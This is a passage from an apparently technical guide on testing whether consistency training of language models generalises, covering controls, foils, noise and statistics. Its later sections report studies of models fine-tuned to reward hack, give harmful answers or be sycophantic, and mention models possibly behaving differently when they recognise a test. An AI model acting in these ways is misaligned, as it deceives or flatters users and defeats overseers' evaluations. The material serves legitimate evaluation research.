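
None of these steps reliably identifies the answer to exclude. The model can fail because the suppression is too weak, or because its preferred alternative is the answer it should avoid. In failed cases, the same mechanism was active but weaker. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, and from 38% to 17% when it failed.

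#### Comparing training methods

The researchers used this diagnosis to design a training method called ALiT. It takes the change that negation already causes in the model's scores for possible answers and enlarges it:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

The factor β is the smallest value, starting from 1, at which another answer outscores the original by a set fraction of the model's initial lead. Suppose the model scores Madrid 10 and Paris 6 on the original question, and Madrid 8 and Paris 7 on the negated one. The initial lead is 4, so if the fraction is one half, Paris must outscore Madrid by 2. This happens at β = 2, where Madrid scores 6 and Paris 8. The correction is therefore stronger when the model is more confident in its original answer.

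The table compares ALiT with three other methods of training Gemma 3 12B, all using questions from one benchmark, PopQA. The variety score is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each category.

| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, five other benchmarks | Right category, five others | Variety, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |
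| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 8.0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 100.0% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 75.2% |
| DPO (preference training) | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 73.6% |

DPO had the best share of changed answers, but on the other benchmarks nearly half of its changed answers were the wrong kind of thing. Supervised fine-tuning had excellent results in every column except the last, where a variety of 8% means that about 92% of its answers in a category were the same. The model had learned one stock reply for cities, another for people, and so on.

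Questions whose original answer is also the model's most common reply to negated questions expose this shortcut. On these, supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while on all other questions it raised the share from 53.2% to 94.8%. ALiT improved both groups, to 40.2% and 67.1%. (Both of these figures are well below ALiT's scores in the table, so they presumably come from a different selection of cases.)

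The five other benchmarks use the same four forms of negation as PopQA, so they don't show whether the training transfers to a new form. An evaluator could test that by training on "not" and "n't", then scoring "by no means" separately.

### Renaming the entities

Replacing familiar entities with new ones checks whether a gain depends on the names in the training data. Invented words are a stricter test, because the model can't have any stored facts about them.

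Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, developed a design that still works well, although the networks they tested are now old. They generated simple sentences from logical words like "all", "some" and "not" and from blocks of six nouns and six verbs. The logical words appeared with every block, but the nouns and verbs of different blocks never mixed. They trained four small networks to identify the logical relation between two sentences, then tested them on 20 new blocks whose nouns and verbs had not appeared in training.

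Some test pairs could be judged without knowing what the new words meant. Exactly one of "all blickets wug" and "some blickets don't wug" must be true, whatever a blicket is. The table compares accuracy on pairs with this relation to accuracy on an ordinary held-out test with familiar words. The figures after ± are standard deviations across blocks.

| Network | Ordinary test, 20 training blocks | New words, 20 training blocks | New words, 185 training blocks |
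|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (GRU) | 95.1 ± 0.2% | 55.7 ± 20.3% | 84.2 ± 12.3% |
| Convolutional | 95.4 ± 0.1% | 73.3 ± 10.8% | 73.7 ± 18.3% |
| Self-attentive | 93.1 ± 0.9% | 23.7 ± 11.5% | 80.0 ± 16.6% |
| InferSent | 96.0 ± 0.5% | 90.7 ± 11.0% | 85.5 ± 14.1% |

All four networks scored above 93% on the ordinary test, with almost no variation between blocks, so that test didn't reveal the problem. With new words, accuracy depended heavily on which nonsense words were in the sentence, even though every block had the same logical structure. More training data helped two of the networks a great deal but didn't remove the variation.

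Evaluators should therefore use many blocks of invented names, since a single block could have made the GRU network look competent or hopeless. They should report the spread between blocks as well as the average, because a model that has learned a relation should do about equally well with every block.

New names can also cause failures unrelated to logic. Goodwin and colleagues checked that their networks' internal representations of the new words were not abnormal in length or position. A language model's tokenizer may split an invented name into rare fragments that the model handles badly. A useful check is to give the model simple tasks involving the invented names, such as repeating a fact that the prompt has just stated. If the model fails these tasks, the names themselves are the problem.

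To test a model's stored beliefs, the evaluator needs real entities that were absent from consistency training. Invented names don't work for this because the prompt has to supply the facts about them.

### Hiding part of the input

If part of an item is enough to predict the right answer, a model can answer correctly without using the relation that the item is supposed to test. To check for this, the evaluator trains a simple classifier on only one part of each item, such as the second sentence, the operator word or the relation phrase. If this partial-input baseline beats guessing on the test set, the items contain a shortcut.

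A word cue of this kind lowered the negation inconsistency that BECEL measured on SNLI. Jang and colleagues found that almost 68% of SNLI's training hypotheses with a negation word have the label "contradiction". A classifier given only the hypothesis can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not".

A model can pass BECEL's negation test for SNLI by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees a negation, because every item is a negated entailment and that is always the right answer. The 14 fine-tuned models had negation inconsistency of at most 30.0% on SNLI, but up to 87.2% on BoolQ and 76.9% on RTE.

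Jang and colleagues tried to compare the effect of the cue with the effect of model design. They calculated how much more inconsistent a model was on another dataset than on SNLI, then divided that by how much more inconsistent it was than the best model of similar size on that other dataset. The smaller GPT-2, for example, had an inconsistency of 75.3% on RTE and 30.0% on SNLI, while the best comparable model had 32.8% on RTE, which gives a ratio of 45.3 / 42.5, or 1.07. The ratio was above 1 in every case for the three model families they examined, and reached 15.3, so they concluded that cues matter more than design.

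That conclusion probably overstates the effect of the cue, because the datasets differ in other ways. For example, SNLI's three labels make BECEL's negation formula more lenient. A classifier given only the hypothesis would have measured the cue more directly.

Balancing the labels usually removes a cue, but a model can still get a perfect self-consistency score for negation by following a simple rule. A model that answers "no" to every statement with "not" and "yes" to every other one scores 100%. Measuring accuracy exposes the rule, because if half of the negated statements are true, such as "an albatross is not a fish", the model gets only half of them right. Double negation exposes it too, because the model would answer "no" to both "an albatross is not a bird" and "it is not the case that an albatross is not a bird", which contradict each other.

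A successful partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but the trained model may not use it. To find out, the evaluator can split the test items by whether the shortcut gives the right answer. If consistency training improves results only on the items where it does, the shortcut probably explains the gain. A failed baseline is weaker evidence that no shortcut exists, because some cues, such as the number of words that two sentences share, appear only when a classifier sees both sentences.

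### Adding foils

A foil is an item that resembles the training examples but for which the relation doesn't hold. Foils test whether the model wrongly applies the relation anyway, while the controls above test whether it still applies the relation when an item looks unfamiliar. The table gives a foil for each of four relation types.

| Trained relation | Foil | Right answer | Answer if the model over-applies the pattern |
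|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Ann is the parent of Ben. Is Ben the parent of Ann? | No | Yes |
| Transitivity | Ann is a friend of Ben, and Ben is a friend of Carl. Is Ann a friend of Carl? | Can't tell | Yes |
| Implication | If it rains, the match is off. The match is off. Is it raining? | Can't tell | Yes |
| Negation | Is "The club has not signed the striker" about sport? | Yes | No |

Existing datasets contain ready-made foils for negation. The WiC negation set that distorted an average in the work on instruction tuning is one.

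A model can apply a learned pattern to cases where it doesn't hold. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) describes this in PairRE, a knowledge-graph model similar to DistMult. After learning from a few examples that a relation is symmetric, PairRE can treat it as symmetric for all entities, including those for which it isn't.

#### A symmetry test that a lookup table can pass

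*Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2025) uses a dataset of 14 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some are symmetric, such as "is a sibling of". Others, such as "is part of" and "is a child of", serve as foils because the original statement rules out the reversed one. The model sees a statement and its reversal and decides whether the first entails or contradicts the second.

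RoBERTa, released in 2019, scored 48.3% before training, about the same as guessing. After training on 48 to 400 examples, depending on the method, it scored 100%. It also scored 100% when codes such as Q7024230 replaced the entities' names.

These results don't establish mastery of symmetry, even though they include both foils and renamed entities, because the right answer depends only on the relation. A 14-entry lookup table that lists "sibling of" as symmetric, "part of" as not symmetric, and so on would also score 100%. Renaming the entities can't expose this shortcut, because the table doesn't use them. A partial-input baseline given only the relation phrase would have exposed it. Yuan and Vlachos describe no split that holds out relations, and they caution that their sentences lack variety and that the problem is far from solved.

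A foil stops being useful once its relation phrase appears in training, because the model can memorise that phrase as one more pattern. The test needs relation phrases that did not appear in consistency training, some symmetric ("is a classmate of") and some not ("is a tenant of").

#### Scoring foils

A model that answers "no" to everything would pass the "parent of" foil. Evaluators should pair each foil with a genuine item in the same format and give credit only when the model gets both right. Every item should offer the same choice of "yes", "no" and "can't tell", or the model will be able to identify the foils by their options.

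*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) studies models that learn a ranking with a few deliberate exceptions. It scores how well they remember the exceptions separately from how well they apply the general order elsewhere. An evaluator testing transitivity can likewise score foils separately, because a single average could hide a model that has stopped applying transitivity altogether.

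Word order can distort results on symmetry. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models did far worse on reversed questions, by similar amounts for symmetric relations and inverse ones (such as parent and child). The likely cause was word order in training, since training on both orders largely removed the gap. A model trained on "Ann is married to Ben" may fail to conclude that Ben is married to Ann even if it understands that marriage is symmetric. Stating the original fact in the prompt reduces this problem.

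### Testing consistency training with correct hints

Earlier tests of consistency training against misleading hints used only hints that named a wrong answer, so a model could pass by ignoring every hint. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) added a control in which the hints named the right answer.

Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained with four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Three methods, from Chua, Irpan, Gautam and their colleagues, train the model to keep its output, internal activity or attention the same whether or not the prompt contains a hint. The fourth, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted answer about as often as it would without the hint. All the training hints were remarks such as "I believe the answer is B", placed before the question,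 and 80% of them were wrong.

The clearest test used questions that the model got wrong both before and after training when it had no hint. The researchers asked each question once with a hint at the right answer and once with a hint at another wrong answer. The table shows how often the model gave the hinted answer before and after training.

| Model and method | Hint is right | Hint is wrong |
|---|---|---|
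| Gemma, output matching | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, activity matching | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, attention matching | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, output matching | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, activity matching | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, attention matching | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, rate matching | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

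Right and wrong hints lost about the same amount of influence with every method. The drop for right hints minus the drop for wrong hints ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues also set a criterion under which training is selective only if the model follows wrong hints at least 5 points less often, and the drop for right hints is at most half as large. On a larger set of questions, with hints at four positions in the prompt, output matching made Gemma follow wrong hints 30.4 points less often and right hints 38.4 points less often, a ratio of 1.26, above the limit of 0.5. The other ratios were between 1.10 and 1.36, except for output matching on Llama, which barely reduced how often the model followed wrong hints.

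This criterion is demanding because the hints contain no evidence, so a model has little basis for telling good hints from bad ones on questions it would get wrong without them. Even before training, the models followed right hints only slightly more often than wrong ones. The researchers point out that all of these training methods reward ignoring the hint, so some loss was to be expected. A fairer control would add a valid reason to some of the hints, because a model with good judgement should follow those.

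Still, using information about which hints were right during training didn't solve the problem. One variant of output matching corrected the model's wrong answers when the hint was right, and dropped the other questions the model got wrong. On Gemma, its ratio was 1.06, and it weakened the response to both kinds of hint less than ordinary output matching did.

#### Position, new hints and letter preferences

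Moving the hint exposed another learned pattern. When the hint came before the question, as in training, the methods reduced how often the models followed wrong hints by 72% to 97%. When it came at the end of the prompt, activity and attention matching achieved reductions of less than 10%, and output matching on Llama made the model follow wrong hints 21% more often. Rate matching on Llama held up best, with a 62% reduction. When output matching was trained with hints at all four positions, its reduction for hints at the end of the prompt rose to 93% on Gemma and 55% on Llama, but it didn't become selective.

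Transfer to five new kinds of hint was also weaker. On Gemma, output matching reduced how often the model followed the trained kind of hint from 49% to 12%, but for the new kinds the rate fell only from 55% to 42%. On Llama, the average rate for the new kinds didn't change. "Held-out" can be ambiguous in this research because some earlier evaluations use it for new questions with the same hint wordings as in training.

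Rate matching seemed to transfer best on Gemma partly because the trained model favoured the letter D. It answered D to 54% of questions without a hint, and a model that favours D will resist most hints at A, B or C. The researchers therefore adjusted the original model's answers to show roughly the same preference for D. This alone reduced how often it followed new kinds of hint from about 60% to 49%. Rate matching reduced this to 30%, a gain of 19 points beyond the letter preference, which is close to the 16 points for output matching.

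The scoring code also caused a false result. At first, the researchers read each answer from the first piece of text the model produced. For output matching on Llama, this method disagreed with the full answer on 19.7% of prompts and made it seem that training led the model to follow new kinds of hints more often.

The models were small and answered with a single letter, but two of the methods were designed for models that write out their reasoning. The results may differ for larger models that reason before answering.

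### A worked item family

Suppose a developer has trained a model on symmetry, using items like "Ann is married to Ben. Is Ben married to Ann?", where the answer was always "yes". The model may have learned symmetry, or it may have memorised a template, answering "yes" whenever the question repeats the statement with the names swapped. The table shows how a model of each kind would answer one family of items, choosing from "yes", "no" and "can't tell".

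| Item | Question | General disposition | Memorised template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained item | Ann is married to Ben. Is Ben married to Ann? | Yes | Yes |
| Surface rewording | Ann's spouse is Ben. Is Ann the spouse of Ben? | Yes | Same as before training |
| Logical rewording | Ann is married to Ben. Is it false that Ben is married to Ann? | No | Yes |
| Renamed version | Zorv is married to Quell. Is Quell married to Zorv? | Yes | Yes |
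| Foil, reversal false | Ann is the parent of Ben. Is Ben the parent of Ann? | No | Yes |
| Foil, reversal unknown | Ann is fond of Ben. Is Ben fond of Ann? | Can't tell | Yes |

The surface rewording keeps the names in the same order, so the template doesn't apply and the model answers as it would have before training. The renamed version doesn't distinguish the two explanations here, because this template works with any names. It would expose a model that had memorised facts about particular couples, though.

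A real evaluation needs harder relations and facts, because most current models would probably answer all six questions correctly before any consistency training. It also needs many families, with different names and relation phrases.

A model that always answers "yes" gets three of these six items right, which looks respectable as an average. It fails if all six must be right, and a model that guesses among the three options would pass only one family in 729. The evaluator still needs a score for each row, because different shortcuts fail on different rows. A model that fails only on renamed items has probably learned names, while one that fails on the foils and the logical rewording has learned the sentence frame.

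## Running the comparison and reading the result

Once the splits and controls are ready, the evaluator has to decide which models to compare and how large a difference counts as a gain. It is best to settle this before training, because anyone who has already seen the scores can usually find a baseline or a threshold that makes them look good. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the splits, the scores, the smallest gain that would matter, and a rule for deciding what each result means.
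2. Train the comparison models, each with several random seeds.
3. Measure the noise by running every model twice on the same questions.
4. Run the final test once, on constraints that nobody used to train or choose a model.
5. Apply the rule, and label any analysis added later as exploratory.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used a similar procedure to test whether fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made two open models more self-interested. Kaplan fixed the main comparison before each experiment, but not the range of scores that would count as no change, and lists this omission as a limitation.

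### The comparison models

The evaluator needs at least four models from the same starting checkpoint, because a before-and-after comparison can't show what caused a gain. The three trained models should get the same number of examples and the same training settings.

| Model | Training | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None beyond the starting checkpoint | The model was already this consistent |
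| Facts only | The same facts, with no consistency term | The gain comes from learning facts, or from fine-tuning of any kind |
| Scrambled constraints | The same questions and loss, but with constraints that join unrelated statements | The gain comes from the format, or from a strategy that satisfies any constraint |
| Consistency-trained | The real constraints | – |

The facts-only model matters because fine-tuning on harmless material can change behaviour by itself. When Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points with reasoning switched off. Anyone who compared a model trained on harmful advice only with the original model would have blamed the harmful advice for part of an effect that correct advice also had. Calanzone and colleagues found that training on facts alone raised implication scores as much as training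 on negation and implication together.

The evaluator has to choose which facts to train the facts-only model on. If a constraint states that A is true and that A implies B, it also teaches the model that B is true. A strict facts-only model therefore learns A and B as separate facts. If it does as well as the consistency-trained model on new constraints, training on the link between A and B didn't help.

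Scrambled constraints are a worthwhile precaution because meaningless training signals can produce large gains. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with automatic graders, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards largely vanished on a newer test, and models from other families improved little or got worse. Memorised test problems are one possible cause, since the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each one.

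To scramble implications, the evaluator keeps every statement but shuffles the consequents, so that "a daffodil is a flower" now implies "a computer is a bird", and removes any shuffled pair that happens to express a real relation. For negation, the evaluator pairs each statement with the negation of a different one. Some shortcuts satisfy real and scrambled constraints equally well. For example, a model can satisfy implications by answering "no" to everything, and negations by answering "no" only to statements with "not". So if the model trained on scrambled constraints scores as high on real constraints as the consistency-trained one, such a shortcut could explain the whole gain.

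In reinforcement learning, the evaluator can scramble the reward instead. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a random reward, given half the time whatever the answer, and an inverted reward, given only for wrong answers. For consistency training, an inverted reward would reward the model for violating constraints. If consistency still rises, the reward isn't the cause.

The scrambled model must start from the same checkpoint as the others. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards and got different outcomes. So a scrambled result from another model, or from an earlier version of the same one, is a poor substitute.

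### Measuring noise

A model may contradict itself only because its answers vary from run to run. Liu and colleagues, whose LoGIST method is discussed under held-out relations, measured this variation by having Qwen3-Next-80B answer the same problems twice. It changed its answer on 2.6% of them. Its answers differed between logically equivalent versions of the problems in 19.2% of cases for one pair of versions and 18.3% for another, so random variation explains only a small part of the inconsistency.

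Even a perfectly coherent model with that much noise would violate about 2.6% of negation constraints, so we should not expect training to eliminate violations.

Liu and colleagues then asked whether answers changed because some versions were harder, in which case most changes should be from right to wrong. Between two of the versions, 12.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 went from right to wrong and 10.8% went from wrong to right, a net change of only 1.7 points, so difficulty can't explain most of the changes. But this argument works only for versions on which the model is about equally accurate. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points between the original problems and the mixed restatements, so difficulty may well have contributed there.

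Kaplan extended the repeat test to whole scores. Each of 40 model versions answered every question twice, and Kaplan treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different models, so the true difference was zero. The measured difference was typically about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. If an evaluator's intervals exclude zero much more often than this in a repeat test, they are too narrow.

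In Kaplan's main comparisons, the grader (the AI model that labelled the answers) accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and randomness in the tested models accounted for most of the rest. Running the same model on different servers moved scores by up to about 3 points, so it is safest to test all the comparison models on one server.

Scores also vary between training runs. If the standard deviation across seeds is 4 points, then with three seeds for each of two models, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of 3.3 points from this source alone. Only more training runs can reduce this error, because adding test items doesn't affect it.

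### How many items

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a rise from 60% to 65%. The usual requirements are 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two models tested on separate sets of independent items, the number of items per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.65, this gives about 1,470 items, where an item is a whole constraint, however many questions it contains. If the score counts only constraints whose antecedent the model accepts, and the model accepts 40% of the antecedents, the evaluator needs about 3,700 constraints to get 1,470 that count.

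Items are rarely independent. Ten rewordings of one constraint, or ten constraints about one animal, tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator corrects for this by multiplying n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (family size − 1) × correlation within a family

For families of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the requirement rises to about 4,100 items, or 411 families. At this correlation, a family of ten provides as much information as 3.6 independent items, and a family of a hundred only as much as 4.8, so adding new families helps much more than adding rewordings to existing ones.

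Corrections of this size occur in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. In Kaplan's data, correlation between rewordings multiplied the variance by up to 3.

Testing both models on the same items reduces the number of items needed, because that number then depends on how many items change between the models. Suppose training fixes 10% of the items and breaks 5%. Detecting the same 5-point rise would take about 460 independent items, or 1,300 in families of ten if the changes are correlated to the same degree. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible.

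Asking each question several times also makes smaller differences detectable when answers vary a lot. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

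The smallest gain the test could reliably have detected is 2.8 times the observed standard error of the difference, at the same power and false-alarm rate. Every result of "no transfer" should include this figure, because a test that could reliably detect only gains of 15 points or more provides little evidence about a gain of 5.

### How many relation types

Testing a model on thousands of symmetry items can measure its improvement on symmetry precisely, but can't show that it improved on relations in general, because symmetry is only one relation.

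Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) illustrates it with a standard thought experiment. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people and finds that they do better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Nouns and verbs as a whole do not differ, but both results are statistically significant because each reflects the particular words chosen. *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination* (Mitterer, 2022) raises the same problem about a study with over 250,000 participants but only 10 names.

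Ball and colleagues showed that a language model's score can depend heavily on the particular words used in a test. They asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often a word appeared in lists of 20 words, with 500 lists per condition. It was right 48.2% of the time when the lists contained "mango" and "peach" and 29.6% when they contained "airedale" and "aspidistra". Rewording the question about mangoes raised the score to 76.2%. These differences are far larger than the ordinary margin of error for 500 lists, which is about 4 points and doesn't account for changes in wording.

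*Beyond statistical significance* (2025) makes the corresponding point about benchmarks, where the choice of tasks is itself a source of sampling error. The calculation for relation types is simple:

standard error of the average gain = √[(variance between relation types + variance of each measured gain) / number of relation types]

Suppose true gains vary between relation types with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the evaluator measures each gain with a standard error of 3 points. With three held-out types, the 95% interval for the average gain over all relation types is about ±26 points. Unlimited items for each type would narrow it only to ±25. Five types would narrow it to ±13, and ten types to ±7.

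Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they assume that the evaluator drew the relation types at random from a larger set, when evaluators actually choose relations that are easy to write questions for. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes mixed-effects models, which estimate variation between items alongside the effect of interest. These models can also estimate variation between relation types, but they can't make up for having only two or three. An evaluator with so few should name them ("the gain extended to symmetry and additivity") and make no claim about relations in general.

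A relation that shows no gain is more informative than one that does. A single well-measured case refutes the claim that training improved consistency on every relation, while gains on two relations don't show whether the others improved.

### A complete example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has trained a model on negation and one-step implication, using statements about animals. Before training, the evaluator wrote down this rule, where "gain" means the improvement over the facts-only model:

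- The gain carries over to a split if its 95% interval excludes zero and it is at least half as large as the in-distribution gain.
- The gain doesn't carry over if its 90% interval lies entirely below a quarter of the in-distribution gain.
- Anything else counts as partial or undecided.

The table gives self-consistency as a percentage, corrected for chance and averaged over three seeds. Each gain has a standard error of 2 percentage points, which accounts for variation from both the choice of items and the training seeds.

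| Test set | Untrained | Scrambled | Facts only | Consistency-trained | Gain over facts only | Share of gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 60 | 64 | 70 | 94 | +24 | – |
| New animals | 60 | 63 | 67 | 88 | +21 | 88% |
| New wordings | 58 | 61 | 64 | 82 | +18 | 75% |
| New domain: household tools | 59 | 60 | 61 | 75 | +14 | 58% |
| Chains of four implications | 45 | 46 | 49 | 55 | +6 | 25% |
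| Symmetry | 62 | 63 | 64 | 66 | +2 | 8% |
| Additivity of probabilities | 40 | 41 | 41 | 40 | −1 | None |

The trained model's score rose 34 points, from 60% to 94%. The facts-only model gained 10 points, which leaves a gain of 24. The scrambled model gained only 4 points, so the format and content-free shortcuts don't explain much.

Under the rule, the gain carries over to new animals, new wordings and the new domain. The estimate for the new domain is rough because both the 14 and the 24 are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the true share could plausibly be between about 40% and 77%.

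Most of the gain does not carry over to longer chains, though the interval there runs from 2 to 10 points, so some improvement is real. Before concluding that the model fails to chain links together, the evaluator should check how many of these chains consist entirely of links that the model accepts.

For symmetry, the 90% interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3, and for additivity from −4.3 to 2.3. Both intervals lie below 6 points, a quarter of 24, so the gain doesn't carry over to either pattern. Suppose also that training directly on symmetry improved it by 20 points, and training directly on additivity improved it by 25. Then both had plenty of room to improve.

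The model's average gain across the six held-out sets is 10 points. A reader who saw only this average would conclude that the training transferred moderately to all six, but the model improved a lot on the relations it had trained on and hardly at all on the others.

The evaluator also checks for vacuous consistency. Here, the share of antecedents the model accepts fell from 61% to 60%, and its accuracy on true and false statements barely changed. On the foils, it did as well as the facts-only model. The evaluator can reasonably conclude that the model learned to respect negation and implication across a fair range of subjects and wordings, which is much more than a memorised template but isn't a general disposition to be coherent.

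### Patterns of results

The rows below can apply together. A model may have learned some facts, for example, and also have improved on the trained relations.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The facts-only model improves as much as the consistency-trained one | The gain comes from the facts or from fine-tuning in general |
| The scrambled model improves as much | The content of the constraints isn't needed to explain the gain |
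| Consistency rises while accuracy or the share of accepted antecedents falls sharply | The consistency may be vacuous |
| Only the in-distribution score rises | The model has learned a narrow patched pattern |
| The gain extends to new entities but not to new wordings | The model has probably learned sentence templates |
| The gain extends to new entities, wordings and domains, but not to new relation types | The model has learned the trained relations, but not coherence in general |
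| Some held-out relations improve and others get worse | A side effect is likely, such as a shift towards "no", so compare how often each answer occurs |
| Every logically independent held-out relation improves, and the controls find no shortcut | The model has become more coherent on a range of relations, and the claim is as broad as that range |
| The interval includes both zero and a gain large enough to matter | The test was too small to decide |

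### Consistently bad answers

A model can pass all of these tests and still behave badly, because agreement between answers doesn't make them right or harmless. Africa and Mani tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They studied agreement across samples, prompts and formats rather than logical relations, but the concern applies to both.

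They first fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults:

- reward hacking, such as writing code that only passes the known test cases
- emergent misalignment, where training on risky financial advice leads to harmful answers on other subjects
- a spurious correlation, where the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance
- sycophancy, where the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

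They then applied seven consistency training methods and measured each fault again. Five fine-tune the model on its own answers after selecting, scoring or revising them. The other two are Chua and colleagues' output matching and Irpan and colleagues' activity matching. The table shows the share of all runs in which each fault became less common, and the average change in percentage points for the two matching methods.

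| Fault | Runs | Fault became less common | Change with output matching | Change with activity matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

(The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but these counts add up to 682.)

Activity matching reduced reward hacking in all 20 of its runs and increased sycophancy in most of its runs. An evaluator who checked only for reward hacking would have called it a success. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that are stable. Their sycophantic models praised and agreed with the user in much the same way every time, while reward hacking took many forms.

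This also explains why Chua, Irpan and their colleagues found that the same methods reduced sycophancy. Their models usually gave sound answers when the prompt contained no misleading cue, so training them to match those answers helped, whereas Africa and Mani's models had already learned to be sycophantic.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the model. Across the five methods that use a model's own answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 in the version tuned to follow instructions. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking got worse in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. An effect measured in a small model may therefore go in the opposite direction in a large one.

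Some of the improvement may also come from damage to the models' general abilities. In the paper's summary by method, the models trained with output matching and activity matching scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be less able to reward hack. The paper's breakdown by base model doesn't match these averages, so the size of the damage is uncertain.

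Africa and Mani also ran a control that resembles the facts-only model. In it, the model trained on its own most likely answers, with no selection for consistency. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average, while sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7). Three of the five selection methods reduced reward hacking by less than this control did. So self-training alone probably explains much of the milder improvement, and selection seems to contribute to the sycophancy. The evidence about sycophancy is weaker because most of the selection methods also sampled their answers more randomly than the control did.

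An evaluator should test for sycophancy, harmful compliance and similar faults before and after consistency training, on a model the same size as the one people will use.

### Can a behavioural test establish a disposition?

A sceptic can object that no set of scores proves that a model has a general disposition to be coherent. Such a disposition includes what the model would do in cases nobody has tested, and any finite set of results could also come from a collection of narrow patterns that happens to cover the test cases.

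Kaplan's results show that this objection matters in practice. After fine-tuning on medical advice that was 75% harmful, Qwen3.5-9B seemed unaffected when it reasoned before answering. Its score for declining self-interested options was within 3 points of the score after training on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower. Testing only with reasoning on would have missed this large change.

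Many consistency training methods train a model on short answers without reasoning, so they may change its immediate answers more than the answers it gives after reasoning. The evaluator should run all the comparison models with and without reasoning and report the two results separately.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AI judges in Kaplan's study rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The change was no larger or smaller on the most test-like questions than on the others. This is some evidence against accidental effects, but Kaplan acknowledges that it doesn't rule out deliberate concealment.

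Internal measurements need the same comparison models as behavioural ones. Kaplan measured a pattern of internal activity associated with power-seeking, and it closely tracked the share of harmful advice. But training on correct advice alone shifted the pattern about twice as far as adding harmful advice did, without making the model's behaviour worse.

A behavioural test can rule out specific shortcuts, even though it can't prove that a model has a general disposition to be coherent. A model that only memorised names should fail on new names, and one that reacts to the word "not" should fail on double negation. If the model passes one of these tests, that is evidence against the corresponding shortcut.

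A sceptic can always revise the proposed pattern to fit the remaining results. But if the pattern has to account for consistency across new entities, wordings, domains and several independent relation types, with reasoning on and off, it becomes so broad that it is equivalent to a general disposition in every condition tested. The disagreement is then only about untested conditions, and the sceptic can make it useful by naming one and predicting that the model will fail there.
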